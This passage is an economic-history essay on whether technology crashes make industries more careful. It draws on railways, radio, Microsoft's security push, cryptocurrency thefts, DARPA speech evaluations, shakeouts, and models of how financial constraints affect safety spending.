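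The panic of 1893 may have delayed compliance with the railroad safety law. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) attributes the delay to the railroads' troubles after the panic, though it wrongly credits Congress with a decision made by the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). In December 1897 the ICC gave the companies two more years to comply, according to the government's catalogue entry for *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*. Two years later they asked for another year. Their officials objected to the great expense, according to a newspaper report in the Utah Digital Newspapers archive, and the ICC granted seven months. The economy had largely recovered by 1899, so the depression can explain the first extension better than the second.

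McDonald's figures for deaths and injuries in coupling make it possible to follow the rates through the depression and the recovery.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
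| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The death rate fell by a third between 1893 and 1894, about six years before the couplers became compulsory in August 1900. The depression probably explains part of the fall. Aldrich finds that work became more dangerous in booms, when companies ran railways, mines and factories at full capacity and hired many new workers. A slump has the opposite effect, so a crash can make a technology safer for a while because people use it less.

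The effect of the equipment is easier to see in the injury rate, which fell by more than half between 1897 and 1901, while business was recovering and the new couplers were spreading. Deaths rose again in the busy years after 1902, although better reporting may account for some of the increase.

Aldrich thinks a change in the cost of accidents did even more. A worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200 before Congress made employers more liable in 1908, and about $2,000 afterward. Congress passed that law six months after the panic of 1907, but it did so to replace a 1906 law that the Supreme Court had struck down, not in response to the crash. Most states then passed laws that compensated injured workers automatically, and large firms set up safety departments to bring the cost down.

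### Radio before the crash

Radio was a safety device for ships before it was entertainment. In January 1909 the liner *Republic* sank after a collision off the American coast, and its wireless operator's calls brought help in time to save nearly everyone. Congress responded in 1910 by requiring radio on large ocean-going passenger ships. But the law required only one operator, who had to sleep. About 1,500 people died after the *Titanic* hit an iceberg in April 1912. The operator on the *Californian*, the nearest ship known to have had radio, had gone to bed before the collision.

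By July Congress had required two operators, a constant watch and an emergency power supply. The Radio Act, passed in August, required licences for stations and operators and gave distress calls priority over other messages.

United Wireless, the largest wireless company in the United States, went bankrupt in 1911 after a court convicted its officers of swindling thousands of shareholders. Prosecutors used existing laws against mail fraud. The radio laws of 1910 and 1912, passed after shipwrecks, did not deal with the sale of shares.

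The next radio law was a response to interference between stations. Broadcasting spread quickly in the early 1920s, and the commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, tried to keep stations apart by assigning each a wavelength. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that he had no power to do so. Within months, about two hundred new stations went on the air, many stations changed wavelength or raised their power, and listeners heard several at once. The Radio Act of February 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission that could refuse licences and assign frequencies. The act protected listeners' reception more than their safety, and it passed two and a half years before RCA's shares collapsed.

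After the crash, Congress passed the Communications Act of 1934, which merged radio and telephone regulation under a new commission. The Act kept most of the 1927 broadcasting rules, so the collapse in radio shares led, at most, to a reorganised regulator.

### Microsoft and the computer worms

Software is a harder case because a crash and a series of accidents happened close together. On 15 January 2002, nearly two years after the internet crash began, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, sent every employee a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of developers took security training and searched their code for flaws.

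Judging by the timing, computer worms seem to have prompted Gates's memo. Worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone opening a file. On 19 July 2001, Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Nimda spread in September, partly through the same software. Gartner, the consultancy that publishes the hype cycle, then advised companies hit by both worms to consider switching to a competitor's server. Gates wrote his memo four months after Nimda.

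The crash may still have made it easier for Microsoft to stop. In 1999 a two-month halt might have let a rival get ahead, but by 2002 many of the internet firms that could have done so had failed. Microsoft also had more than $35 billion in cash, so it could afford the halt. But the company used the halt to work on security because of the worms, not the crash.

In response to more worms in 2003, Microsoft made security reviews a required part of writing its main products in 2004. That year it also released a Windows update that turned on a firewall by default. By Microsoft's count, it issued 24 serious security bulletins in the first year of its 2003 server system, compared with 62 for the version released in 2000.

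The reviews lasted through the next boom, in cloud computing, but security became less of a priority. In 2023 hackers linked to China got into the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. A US government review board concluded in April 2024 that the company's security culture was inadequate. The next month Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Gates had written much the same 22 years earlier. A break-in had again prompted the message, at a time when Microsoft's shares were near a record.

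### Thefts, audits and reserves in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrencies have had enough crashes and thefts to compare the two year by year. The totals below are approximate and come from Chainalysis, a firm that traces tokens, except the last, which covers a single theft.

| Year | Bitcoin's price | Stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Fell all year | $1.5 billion |
| 2019 | Partial recovery | $0.5 billion |
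| 2020 | Rose from spring | $0.5 billion |
| 2021 | Peaked in November | $3.3 billion |
| 2022 | Crashed | $3.8 billion |
| 2023 | Recovered | $1.7 billion |
| 2024 | Passed its old high | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | Peaked in October | $3.4 billion |
| 2026 | A year after the peak | $6.3 billion from Binance alone |

Thefts dropped after both crashes and rose again as the market recovered, so the yearly totals show no lasting caution. The drop isn't good evidence of temporary caution either, because after a crash the same number of stolen tokens is worth fewer dollars and there is less money in the system to steal.

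One part of the industry did improve. Some lending and trading services run as public programs on a blockchain, with no company holding customers' tokens. Thieves took about $3.1 billion from these services in 2022. Chainalysis found that losses stayed low in 2024 and 2025 even after customers' money returned, and thought better security was a likely reason.

A good deal of the improvement came from code audits, in which outside specialists search a program for flaws before it handles money. Audits became common after a theft in June 2016 from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. When an investor asked for money back, the program sent the payment before it reduced the investor's balance. The attacker's program requested another withdrawal each time it received a payment, so it withdrew the same balance many times and took tokens worth more than $50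 million. Bitcoin's price was rising at the time, and audits then spread during the boom of 2017, when start-ups advertised them to buyers.

A code audit does not guarantee security. The lending service Euler lost about $197 million in March 2023 even though several firms had checked its code. Thieves could also get around well-checked code by stealing the secret keys that control an exchange's wallets.

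The crashes have a better claim to proof of reserves, which an exchange publishes to show that it still has its customers' tokens. If customer $i$ has a balance $b_i$ and the exchange controls tokens worth $A$, the exchange wants to prove that

$$A \ge L, \qquad L=\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

An exchange can demonstrate $A$ by moving tokens on request or by signing a message with its keys. To prove $L$ without publishing every customer's balance, it needs a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that nobody can feasibly forge. In the simplest version, the exchange computes a code for each customer's balance, then combines the codes in pairs, computing a new code and a summed balance for each pair. It repeats this until one code and the total $L$ remain, and publishes both. With $n$ customers, each can check that $L$ includes their balance using about $\log_2 n$ intermediate codes,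 or 27 for 100 million customers.

Kraken and a few other exchanges published such proofs in 2014, after Mt. Gox failed. The practice faded in the next boom, then returned within weeks of FTX's collapse in November 2022, when frightened customers were withdrawing their money. Binance and several other large exchanges were still publishing proofs when prices peaked in October 2025, so this time the practice has survived a boom. The proofs protect customers against an exchange that spends their deposits, much as investor-protection laws do, but they don't stop theft. They can also mislead if the exchange borrows tokens for the day or leaves out some of its debts.

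On 29 October 2026 thieves emptied internet-connected wallets belonging to Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Deutscher's *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (2026) reports the theft as a record, and the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's account in EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the attackers used a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets. An audit of public code would not have covered any of these methods.

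Binance promised to cover its users' losses, according to The Insider's *Hackers steal $6.3 billion from Binance in largest cryptocurrency theft in history* (2026), and said two days after the theft that it had replaced 98 percent of the affected tokens. By then it had also got about $3 billion frozen, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Its ability to cover the losses reflects its size more than its precautions. The theft was larger than the industry's total losses in any earlier year, and it came after three crashes and twelve years of warnings since Mt. Gox.

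### A funding cut that changed research

The best counterexample comes from government-funded research on language and speech. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American agencies paid for attempts to translate Russian by computer. In 1966 a committee led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, the telephone company's research centre, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The agencies withdrew nearly all their funding.

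In his 1969 letter *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Pierce accused the field of winning money through glamour and deceit. Researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, he wrote, and "no simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained." The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, nevertheless began a five-year speech programme in 1971. The most successful system recognised about a thousand words, but only in sentences that followed a narrow set of patterns. DARPA felt it had not got what it had paid for and stopped funding the work for about ten years.

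Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits him with an approach that was proof against glamour and deceit because it relied on evaluation. Every team worked on the same task with the same training recordings. A neutral government laboratory, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then gave them new recordings and scored the transcripts. The Linguistic Data Consortium has notes on five of these tests, held in March and October 1987, June 1988, and February and October 1989.

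The usual score was the word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

The error rate is $(S + D + I)/N$, where $N$ is the number of words spoken, $S$ the number the system got wrong, $D$ the number it missed and $I$ the number it added. A system that gets four words wrong, misses three and adds two in a passage of 100 words has an error rate of 9 percent. A team could no longer impress a sponsor with a well-rehearsed demonstration, because everybody could compare its error rate with the others'.

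The practice has outlasted later booms. DARPA extended it to translation and news broadcasts in the 1990s. Researchers in other fields copied it, and shared tests of image recognition helped start the present AI boom in 2012. In 2017 Church called shared tasks and public rankings of systems commonplace.

The funding cut changed practice, as many falls in share prices had not, because of the conditions on which funding returned. Mark Liberman, a linguist who wrote a history of the field with Wayne, argues that the tests allowed funding to start, because they answered Pierce's complaint, and then to continue, because the sponsor could see error rates falling. DARPA was the main source of money for university speech research, so a team that disliked the tests had few other sources of funding. By contrast, investors who return to a technology after a crash compete to buy shares, so a company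 that finds one investor's conditions too strict can usually sell to another.

Researchers also had reasons to keep using the tests after particular DARPA programmes ended. Shared recordings saved each team the expense of collecting its own, and a small group with a good idea could beat a famous laboratory. The automatic coupler spread for a similar reason, since it saved railroads labour as well as preventing finger injuries.

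The case is still an imperfect match for a market crash. Nobody had bought shares in speech recognition, and the first test came about eighteen years after Pierce's letter, so the cut did not change practice until Wayne made use of it. By then computers were much cheaper, and researchers at IBM had shown in the 1970s that statistical methods worked well for speech. Such methods need large collections of recordings and a score to improve, so some form of shared testing might have developed anyway. Wayne's tests also made researchers more careful about their claims, which is different from making a product safe, because a wrong word in a weather report adds as much to a system's error rate as a wrong dose in a doctor's dictation.

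## Who is left after a crash, and whether fewer firms means more care

A crash could make an industry more careful even if nobody in it learned anything. If the careless firms failed and the careful ones survived, the average firm would be more careful than before.

### How a shakeout works

A shakeout starts when funding stops. The amount investors promised to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001, according to *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006). The number of internet firms going public fell from 44 in the third quarter of 1999 to zero in the last quarter of 2000.

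Goldfarb and colleagues use a model to explain why investors left altogether when they could have moved their money to better firms. Many venture capitalists believed, like the managers of eToys, that an internet firm had to "Get Big Fast". By early 2000 they could see the strategy failing, and in the model they would have carried on with smaller bets. But the people who supplied their money couldn't tell a fund that had changed its approach from one that hadn't, so they stopped financing both. If the model is right, fund managers who have learned the lesson lose their funding in a crash along with those who have not.

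Firms that can't pay their costs out of sales then run out of cash. The three economists followed 788 internet firms that had asked one American venture fund for money and had got as far as selling something online. In 2004, 48 percent were still in business, counting 57 that other companies had bought. Some of the firms were only a few years old by then, so the economists estimated the chance of lasting $t$ years by multiplying the chances of surviving each year:

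$$\hat{S}_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_k}{r_k}\right)$$

$r_k$ is the number of firms under observation at age $k$, and $d_k$ is the number that closed at that age. Suppose 20 of 100 firms close in their first year, and 6 of the 40 survivors old enough to follow for a second year close in that year. Two-year survival is then 0.8 × 0.85, or 68 percent. By this measure, 53 percent of the internet firms lasted five years.

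About 14 percent of the internet firms closed in an average year after 1999, which is no worse than in other young industries. In the shakeout of 1910 and 1911, 21 percent of American car makers left the industry each year, and 30 percent of tyre makers left in 1921. Counting takeovers as survival lowers the closure rate for internet firms, but the sample probably contained more weak start-ups than the industry as a whole, which would raise it.

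Survivors and outsiders then buy what the failed firms built. Iridium, a satellite telephone company, had invested around $6 billion by the time it went bankrupt in August 1999, and private investors later bought it for $25 million, according to Caslon, an Australian research site. To earn 10 percent on their money, the first owners needed $600 million a year above running costs, while the new owners needed $2.5 million.

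Unused capacity also lowers prices for those who come later. In June 2001 the Deseret News reported that only 5 percent of the optical fibre in the ground was active. Long-distance capacity became cheap, and a new firm could rent it instead of building its own network. Lower entry costs help users, but they also open the industry to newcomers who did not live through the crash.

### What each crash did to the industry

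British railways merged while their shares were still falling. *Railway Amalgamation and Combination* notes the many amalgamations in 1846, the year after the peak. That year several large companies formed the London and North Western, whose paid-up capital exceeded the Bank of England's by the end of 1850. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) reports that companies founded before 1843 ran an average of 36 miles of line in 1843 and 153 in 1850. About a third of the railways that Parliament authorised in the boom never opened. Some promoters ran out of money, some sold out to a larger rival, and some had never meant to build. Fifteen companies held 61 percent of the industry's capital in 1850 and 80 percent in 1870, even though the number of companies grew from 180 to 430.

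American railways went bankrupt on a larger scale, but the trains kept running. When a railway couldn't pay its debts, a court appointed a receiver to run it while the owners and lenders negotiated. Daggett (1908), in *Railroad Reorganization*, counts more than 27,000 miles of line passing to receivers in 1893. By that December, receivers ran 24 percent of the country's mileage, including lines that had failed earlier, according to the business weekly Bradstreet's. About a third of the mileage went through bankruptcy between 1893 and 1897, according to EBSCO's *Panic of 1893*.

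The banker J. P. Morgan reorganised many of the largest lines. *The Railroads* describes how he took over a bankrupt railway, put in enough new capital to keep it running, cut its costs and arranged agreements with competing lines. For some years afterwards a voting trust, a small group that controlled the company on the investors' behalf, made sure it kept to those agreements. Lenders had to give up part of what the railway owed them. Most of the reorganisations of the 1890s were complete by 1899. By Daggett's figures, the railways' gross earnings rose from $1.3 billion that year to $2.3 billion in 1906.

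Radio makers had begun to fail before the crash of 1929. Around the start of 1930, an official of the makers' association predicted in Radio Broadcast that there would be fewer manufacturers and that those who remained would earn more. American radio sales fell from $600 million in 1929 to about $130 million in 1932, according to the trade magazine Radio Today. Many manufacturers did go, including Grigsby-Grunow, which had made more sets than any other company in 1929, according to Time's *Business*, and was bankrupt by 1934.

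But the radio shakeout didn't leave a few dominant firms. RCA's patents had seemed likely to give it a monopoly, yet it sold fewer than a quarter of sets between 1922 and 1927, according to *Bringing radio into America's homes* (Scott and Walker, 2016). Antitrust pressure forced it to license its patents to rivals (*Patents, Antitrust, and the Evolution of the Early British and American Radio*), and Time counted 34 set makers and 14 tube makers among the licensees. RCA remained the leading set maker by value, but in 1940 the largest maker of sets had only 14.4 percent of sales and the top three had 37.4 percent.

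The internet crash did more damage to the companies that carried the traffic. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the telecom boom from 1997, after changes in technology and regulation had made the market very hard to forecast. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies* put the industry's debts at $650 billion in 2001, with $14 billion of bonds already in default that year. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, the service providers that suffered least were the Baby Bells, the local telephone companies created by the 1984 break-up of the AT&T monopoly. By early 2006 two of them had bought AT&T and MCI, the company that emerged from WorldCom's bankruptcy.

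One buyer of failing cryptocurrency firms turned out to be insolvent itself. As lenders and brokers collapsed in the summer of 2022, FTX offered credit to the lender BlockFi, and that September it won the auction for the broker Voyager with a bid worth about $1.4 billion. In November Binance, already the largest exchange, agreed to buy FTX but withdrew a day later, and FTX went bankrupt.

| Industry | The shakeout | What remained |
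|---|---|---|
| British railways | About a third of authorised lines never opened | 15 companies with 61% of capital in 1850 and 80% in 1870 |
| American railways | About a third of mileage bankrupt, 1893–97 | Larger systems, several under Morgan's control |
| American radio makers | Sales down 78%, 1929–32 | Many makers; the largest had 14.4% of sales in 1940 |
| Internet firms | 47% closed within five years | 376 of the 788 in the sample, mostly small |
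| American telephone networks | $14 billion of bonds in default in part of 2001 | Local companies, which bought the big long-distance ones |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | FTX and several lenders failed in 2022 | Binance, still the largest in 2026 |

### What selects the survivors

Companies with modest debts had a better chance of surviving. Daggett studied seven large American railways that failed between 1892 and 1896. All had promised more in interest and other fixed payments than they could earn in a bad year. An eighth, the Rock Island, had followed a conservative policy and paid dividends throughout the 1890s. Its caution ended in the next boom, when the Moore brothers, who were company promoters, got control of it. They reorganised it in 1902 and extended it until its credit suffered, and it went into receivership in 1915.

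Radio offers a similar case. Zenith, which outlived most of its rivals, planned production around orders its wholesalers had already committed to, and made too few sets rather than too many. Scott and Walker report that contemporaries credited this system for Zenith's success from the mid-1920s.

This is evidence about care with the company's own money, and a railway with few debts could still have poor brakes. Taking care over the product did not protect radio makers. In the 1920s the leading brands competed on quality and service, but in the Depression buyers turned to the "midget", a small, much cheaper set that firms outside the mainstream industry had introduced. Atwater Kent, a leading maker of the 1920s, closed its factory in 1936. Many cheap sets of the 1930s left out the transformer that separates a radio from the house current, so anyone who touched the bare metal inside could get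 a shock.

Among internet firms, Goldfarb and colleagues found no measurable link between how much money a firm had raised and how long it lasted. Firms in the top 5 percent for funding did survive more often, but this advantage disappeared after the economists accounted for the year each firm started, since well-funded firms tended to have started earlier. Of the 138 firms that had raised at least $3 million, 69 had closed by 2004. Money may have helped firms through the crash, while the expensive strategy that came with it hurt them enough to cancel the benefit. Venture capitalists may also have closed some businesses that a founder would have been content to keep running at a small profit.

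*Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, contrasts two online grocers. Webvan rushed to be first and went bankrupt in 2001, while FreshDirect took time to perfect its supply chain in New York and was still growing slowly there years later. But FreshDirect only began deliveries in 2002, so it didn't have to keep a working business alive through the crash.

Timing explains why at least one well-known company, Amazon, survived. In February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked, it borrowed €690 million from European investors. It lost $1.4 billion that year. A few months later it would have struggled to borrow nearly as much, and it might have failed as Webvan did. The Baby Bells were lucky in a different way, because they had inherited millions of paying customers from a monopoly.

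In cryptocurrencies the evidence is mixed. The collapse of FTX, which had misused its customers' deposits, removed a dangerous firm from the market, but Binance kept its position despite its guilty plea over money laundering. A crash quickly exposes a firm that can't return its customers' money, but does much less to expose poor security or weak checks on criminals, because those faults don't make a firm run out of cash when prices fall.

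The *Los Angeles Times* in 2002 called the telecom collapse a normal shakeout of "inadequate concepts and companies". That seems fair if "inadequate" means unable to pay. Shakeouts generally favor firms with low debts, early funding and existing customers, and I know of no case here in which one favored firms for their safety.

### Whether a few large firms take more care

Even if a shakeout doesn't favour careful firms, fewer firms might be easier to make careful. An inspector can visit fifteen companies more thoroughly than four hundred, and fifteen can agree on a common standard at one meeting. A large firm also has a reputation to lose and more money to spend on testing. When dozens of makers compete mainly on price, they can become less careful, as the cheap radios of the 1930s show.

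A dominant firm can also shape an industry's engineering through its licence terms. RCA charged its licensees a percentage of a radio's wholesale price, while in Britain the Marconi company charged a fixed sum for each tube. British tube makers therefore developed complicated tubes that did several jobs at once, and British sets cost more to make. Neither company was trying to improve safety, but a firm in that position could make safe design a condition of its licences.

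Electricity is the best example of a concentrated industry under government supervision. Janeway, in *Productive Bubbles*, explains that power stations cost a great deal to build and very little to run, so competing suppliers would cut prices until all of them lost money. American governments let electricity companies have local monopolies and in return limited their prices and profits. That bargain works when the supplier can't move its wires elsewhere, but a cryptocurrency exchange can move to another country.

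But large firms have more influence over the people who inspect them. According to Mahoney, the big investment banks gained from the Securities Act of 1933. A regulator that depends on a few firms for its information may also come to see problems as they do. Customers, meanwhile, lose the option of leaving. According to Campbell and Turner, two thirds of the routes of Britain's established railways still had no competition from another company in 1850, so a passenger who disliked the brakes on one of those lines couldn't choose another railway. Morgan's agreements between American railways were also meant to reduce competition, although the price wars they ended had helped to bankrupt the lines. In 1875 the fare from Chicago to New York fell from $22 to $15.

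Concentration also means that each mistake can do more damage. Thieves could take a record amount from Binance because it held so much, although a small exchange could not have promised to cover its customers' losses.

Britain's railways provide the longest test. Although the industry was concentrated by 1870, most of the main companies resisted better brakes until the 1889 Act. Having few firms probably made that law easier to enforce, but it had not led them to act without one. If a crash led AI developers to merge, they too might not take more care unless a law required it.

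### What the failed firms leave behind

Some economists argue that a crash leaves society richer even if it teaches investors nothing. Janeway calls a bubble productive when speculation pays for a technology that can transform the economy. After the British railway crash, he writes, "no one tore up the railways". American generating capacity rose from 13 million to 33 million kilowatts during the boom of the 1920s, and the power stations remained after the companies' share prices fell. He limits the argument to bubbles that investors finance mainly by buying shares. When banks lend heavily to speculators, as they did before 2008, the damage spreads through the whole economy.

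Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, explains why ordinary investors would build too little. A firm goes ahead with a research project if the return to the firm, $r_f$, exceeds its cost of capital, $k$. Society gains from the project if the return to everybody, $r_s$, exceeds $k$. So a profit-seeking firm turns down every project for which

$$r_f < k < r_s$$

Typical estimates put the return to the firm, $r_f$, at 10 to 15 percent and the return to society, $r_s$, at 40 to 85 percent. The return to society is higher because other firms copy and build on a new idea. Suppose capital costs 12 percent, and a project would return 8 percent to the firm and 45 percent to society. A sober investor would refuse it, but an investor in a boom who expects a 30 percent return would pay for it. The economist William Nordhaus, cited by Harford, estimated that American companies kept only 3.7 percent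 of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers.

Morck goes further and suggests that countries whose institutions permit manias grow faster, so those institutions persist. On this view, everyone else benefits when investors keep forgetting, and lasting caution among them would slow growth. But the estimates of $r_s$ are averages for ordinary corporate research, so they are a poor guide to the last project funded during a mania, such as a third railway between the same two towns.

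Historians of the railway booms make much the same objection. William Quinn told Harford that paying for railways through a bubble, while much of Europe used central planning, left Britain with a very inefficient network that still causes problems. Quinn's co-author John Turner measured part of the waste with Campbell. They found that the established companies served 11,761 people per mile of line in 1843 and 7,013 in 1850, as they spread into thinly populated districts and duplicated routes. The York and North Midland earned 10.1 percent on the lines it had before the boom and lost 0.3 percent on the lines it added during the boom.

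In 1844 a British government Railway Board began reviewing proposed lines with a national network in mind. Parliament ignored more than a third of its recommendations, and the Board ended in July 1845. That autumn, promoters of an estimated 1,263 new railway schemes tried to meet the deadline for Parliament's next session.

The managers who built the extra lines may have been acting sensibly. Campbell and Turner used timetables to estimate how much competition the established companies would have faced if they had merged but built nothing, while rivals built the same lines. It was more than they actually faced. Each company was better off building if the others built, even though shareholders as a group would have done better if nobody had. A manager who remembered the previous crash would have faced the same choice.

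Passengers got some benefit from the shareholders' losses. Between 1843 and 1850, journeys rose by 180 percent but fare revenue rose by only 109 percent, so the average fare per journey fell by about a quarter. Odlyzko is less sure about the boom of the 1860s, and told Harford it is debatable whether the public gained more from it than investors lost.

Whether companies built too much fibre is less clear than the 5 percent figure suggests. Digging the trench is the expensive part, so companies laid far more strands than they needed right away. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes companies owned from those they swapped or leased, and finds too much entry only when it counts both kinds. The bigger mistake was where companies spent their money. The Deseret News described a glut of long-distance lines and a shortage of the local connections that homes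 and businesses needed to use them.

Cryptocurrencies have left less behind, since the special chips that create new bitcoins are good for little else. The miners' buildings and power connections have proved more useful. Core Scientific, one of the largest American bitcoin-mining companies, was in bankruptcy from December 2022 to January 2024. That June it agreed to house computers for CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI.

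## What firms do to safety spending when money runs short

Firms that survive a crash usually have less money, and cutting safety spending is one way to save some. A firm may cut back because it could never pay for the harm it might cause, so it has little to lose from causing more. It may also cut back because it can't raise the cash for precautions, even ones that would eventually pay for themselves.

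### The judgment-proof firm

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages that a court might award against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this weakens the firm's incentive to avoid causing harm. Someone with $30,000 can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 claim than a $30,000 one. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear power station. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the company would lose at most $100 million, so it might build a station that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on running it safely.

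Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, put the argument in a short formula. Suppose the law makes a firm pay for any accident it causes. The firm spends $x$ on safety, the chance of an accident is $p(x)$, the harm would be $L$, and the firm owns assets worth $W$. It chooses $x$ to minimise

$$x + p(x)\,\min(L, W)$$

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, because nobody can collect more than the firm has. For example, suppose $p(x) = 0.2e^{-x/2}$ and $L = 100$, with all money in millions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing has a 20 percent chance of an accident, and each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The firm stops spending when one more dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected damages. For assets $W$ between 10 and 100, it therefore spends $x = 2\ln(W/10)$.

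| Firm's assets ($ million) | Spending on safety ($ million) | Chance of an accident | Spending plus expected harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 4.6 | 2% | 6.6 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 4% | 7.2 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 6.7% | 8.9 |
| 10 or less | 0 | 20% | 20 |

The firm with $30 million spends $2.4 million less on safety than the richest firm, but this adds about $4.7 million to the expected harm to other people. A crash can have this effect with no change in the technology, because a start-up that could have sold new shares to pay a $100 million claim may have only $30 million in the bank once investors stop buying.

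A negligence rule can soften the problem, because a firm pays only if it took less care than a court thinks reasonable. A firm that spends the full $4.6 million owes nothing after an accident, so it has more reason to spend that much than under a rule that makes it pay regardless. In the example, any firm with more than about $37 million would take full care. The firm with $30 million still wouldn't, and courts often struggle to decide what care is reasonable for a new technology.

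### Whether a firm near failure might overspend

Beard objected in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) to Shavell's assumption that care takes effort, like paying attention while driving, and leaves the firm's assets intact. A railway that pays for crossing gates has less money left if an accident happens anyway. Beard argued that a firm that might go bankrupt can therefore take too much care as well as too little. Miceli and Segerson explain that victims can't collect a dollar the firm has already spent on care. Since the firm would have lost that dollar in an accident, spending it on care effectively costs slightly less than a dollar, and the discount equals the chance of an accident.

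Beard's objection is correct but matters little when accidents are unlikely. In the example, a firm that takes proper care has about a 2 percent chance of an accident, so the discount is only two cents on the dollar. With Beard's change to the formula, the firm overspends only if its assets are between about $102.6 million and $104.6 million, and then by no more than about $40,000. Firms with fewer assets still underspend. The objection would matter more for a firm whose accidents are frequent and large compared with its assets.

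Miceli and Segerson note that if a firm's assets don't cover both sides' legal bills, victims gain nothing by suing, so the firm spends nothing on care. A slightly richer firm may spend just enough on care to leave itself too poor to be worth suing. That is more than it would otherwise spend, but its purpose is to avoid a lawsuit rather than to prevent accidents.

### Insurance and rules

Compulsory insurance seems like the natural solution, since few judgment-proof firms would buy full cover voluntarily. If the firm with $30 million insured itself for $100 million, 70% of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. A law requiring full cover makes the firm face the whole expected cost of its activity, so it may decide not to build the dangerous plant.

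Shavell warns that insurance can backfire. If the insurer can check a firm's precautions and charge careful firms less, the firm has good reason to be careful. An insurer can easily see whether a safety device is in place, but it is harder to find out how well a company trains its operators. If the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured firm has even less reason to take care than one that stands to lose its own $30 million.

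His other remedies all have drawbacks. A minimum level of assets would keep out some small firms that would have been careful. Making parent companies or shareholders liable works only if they have money of their own and some control over the firm. Direct safety rules work whatever the firm owns, if the regulator knows what to require, but they don't stop a firm from entering a business whose remaining risks are too great. Managers may fear prison even when their company has nothing left to lose, but criminal punishment is expensive for society.

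### When a firm can't raise the money

A firm may also want to spend on safety but be unable to. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) argues that safety spending pays off slowly, through fewer stoppages and lawsuits, while the firm has to pay for it now. Serious accidents are also rare, so managers find it hard to show lenders or shareholders that the money did any good. A firm short of cash may therefore put off precautions that would earn back their cost. The British law of 1889 that forced railways to install better brakes addressed this problem by also letting them borrow to pay for the work.

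Companies don't generally keep a separate account of what they spend on safety, so nobody can measure these cuts directly. Cohn and Wardlaw used injuries instead. They matched records of individual American workplaces from a yearly government survey with the parent companies' accounts for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms differ), its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate, or 6.5 percent for injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. The rate is per hour worked, and the comparison is between firms in the same industry and year, so a general slump in which people work less doesn't explain the result.

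The link between debt and injuries may still have another cause. Badly run firms could have both heavy debts and frequent accidents, and firms with dangerous machinery can borrow more because the machinery is good security for a loan. Comparing each workplace with itself over time removes much of this problem. Injuries were also linked to earlier debt but not to later debt, which suggests accidents weren't causing the borrowing.

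Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at three events that gave some firms more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

| Event | Firms affected | Estimated effect on injuries of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| American tax holiday, 2004 | Firms that could cheaply bring home foreign profits | 8.7% fewer when cash rose |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Firms with a lot of debt about to fall due | 11.9% more when cash fell |
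| Changes in the oil price, 2002–09 | Workplaces outside the oil industry whose owners also sold oil | 8.4% fewer when cash rose |

The test based on the financial crisis comes closest to a technology market crash, but it is the weakest of the three, because the two groups of workplaces differed noticeably before the crisis and their injury rates were already moving differently. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces at 19 firms. Still, all three tests link less cash to more injuries, and the effects were larger in firms with more debt in both tests where Cohn and Wardlaw checked this. The likeliest explanation is that lack of money does raise injuries, by perhaps a tenth for a large loss of cash.

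An earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, found instead that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Its sample was small, and it counted recorded violations rather than injuries. Both findings may be true, because a firm that cuts training may have more injuries without breaking any rule that inspectors check.
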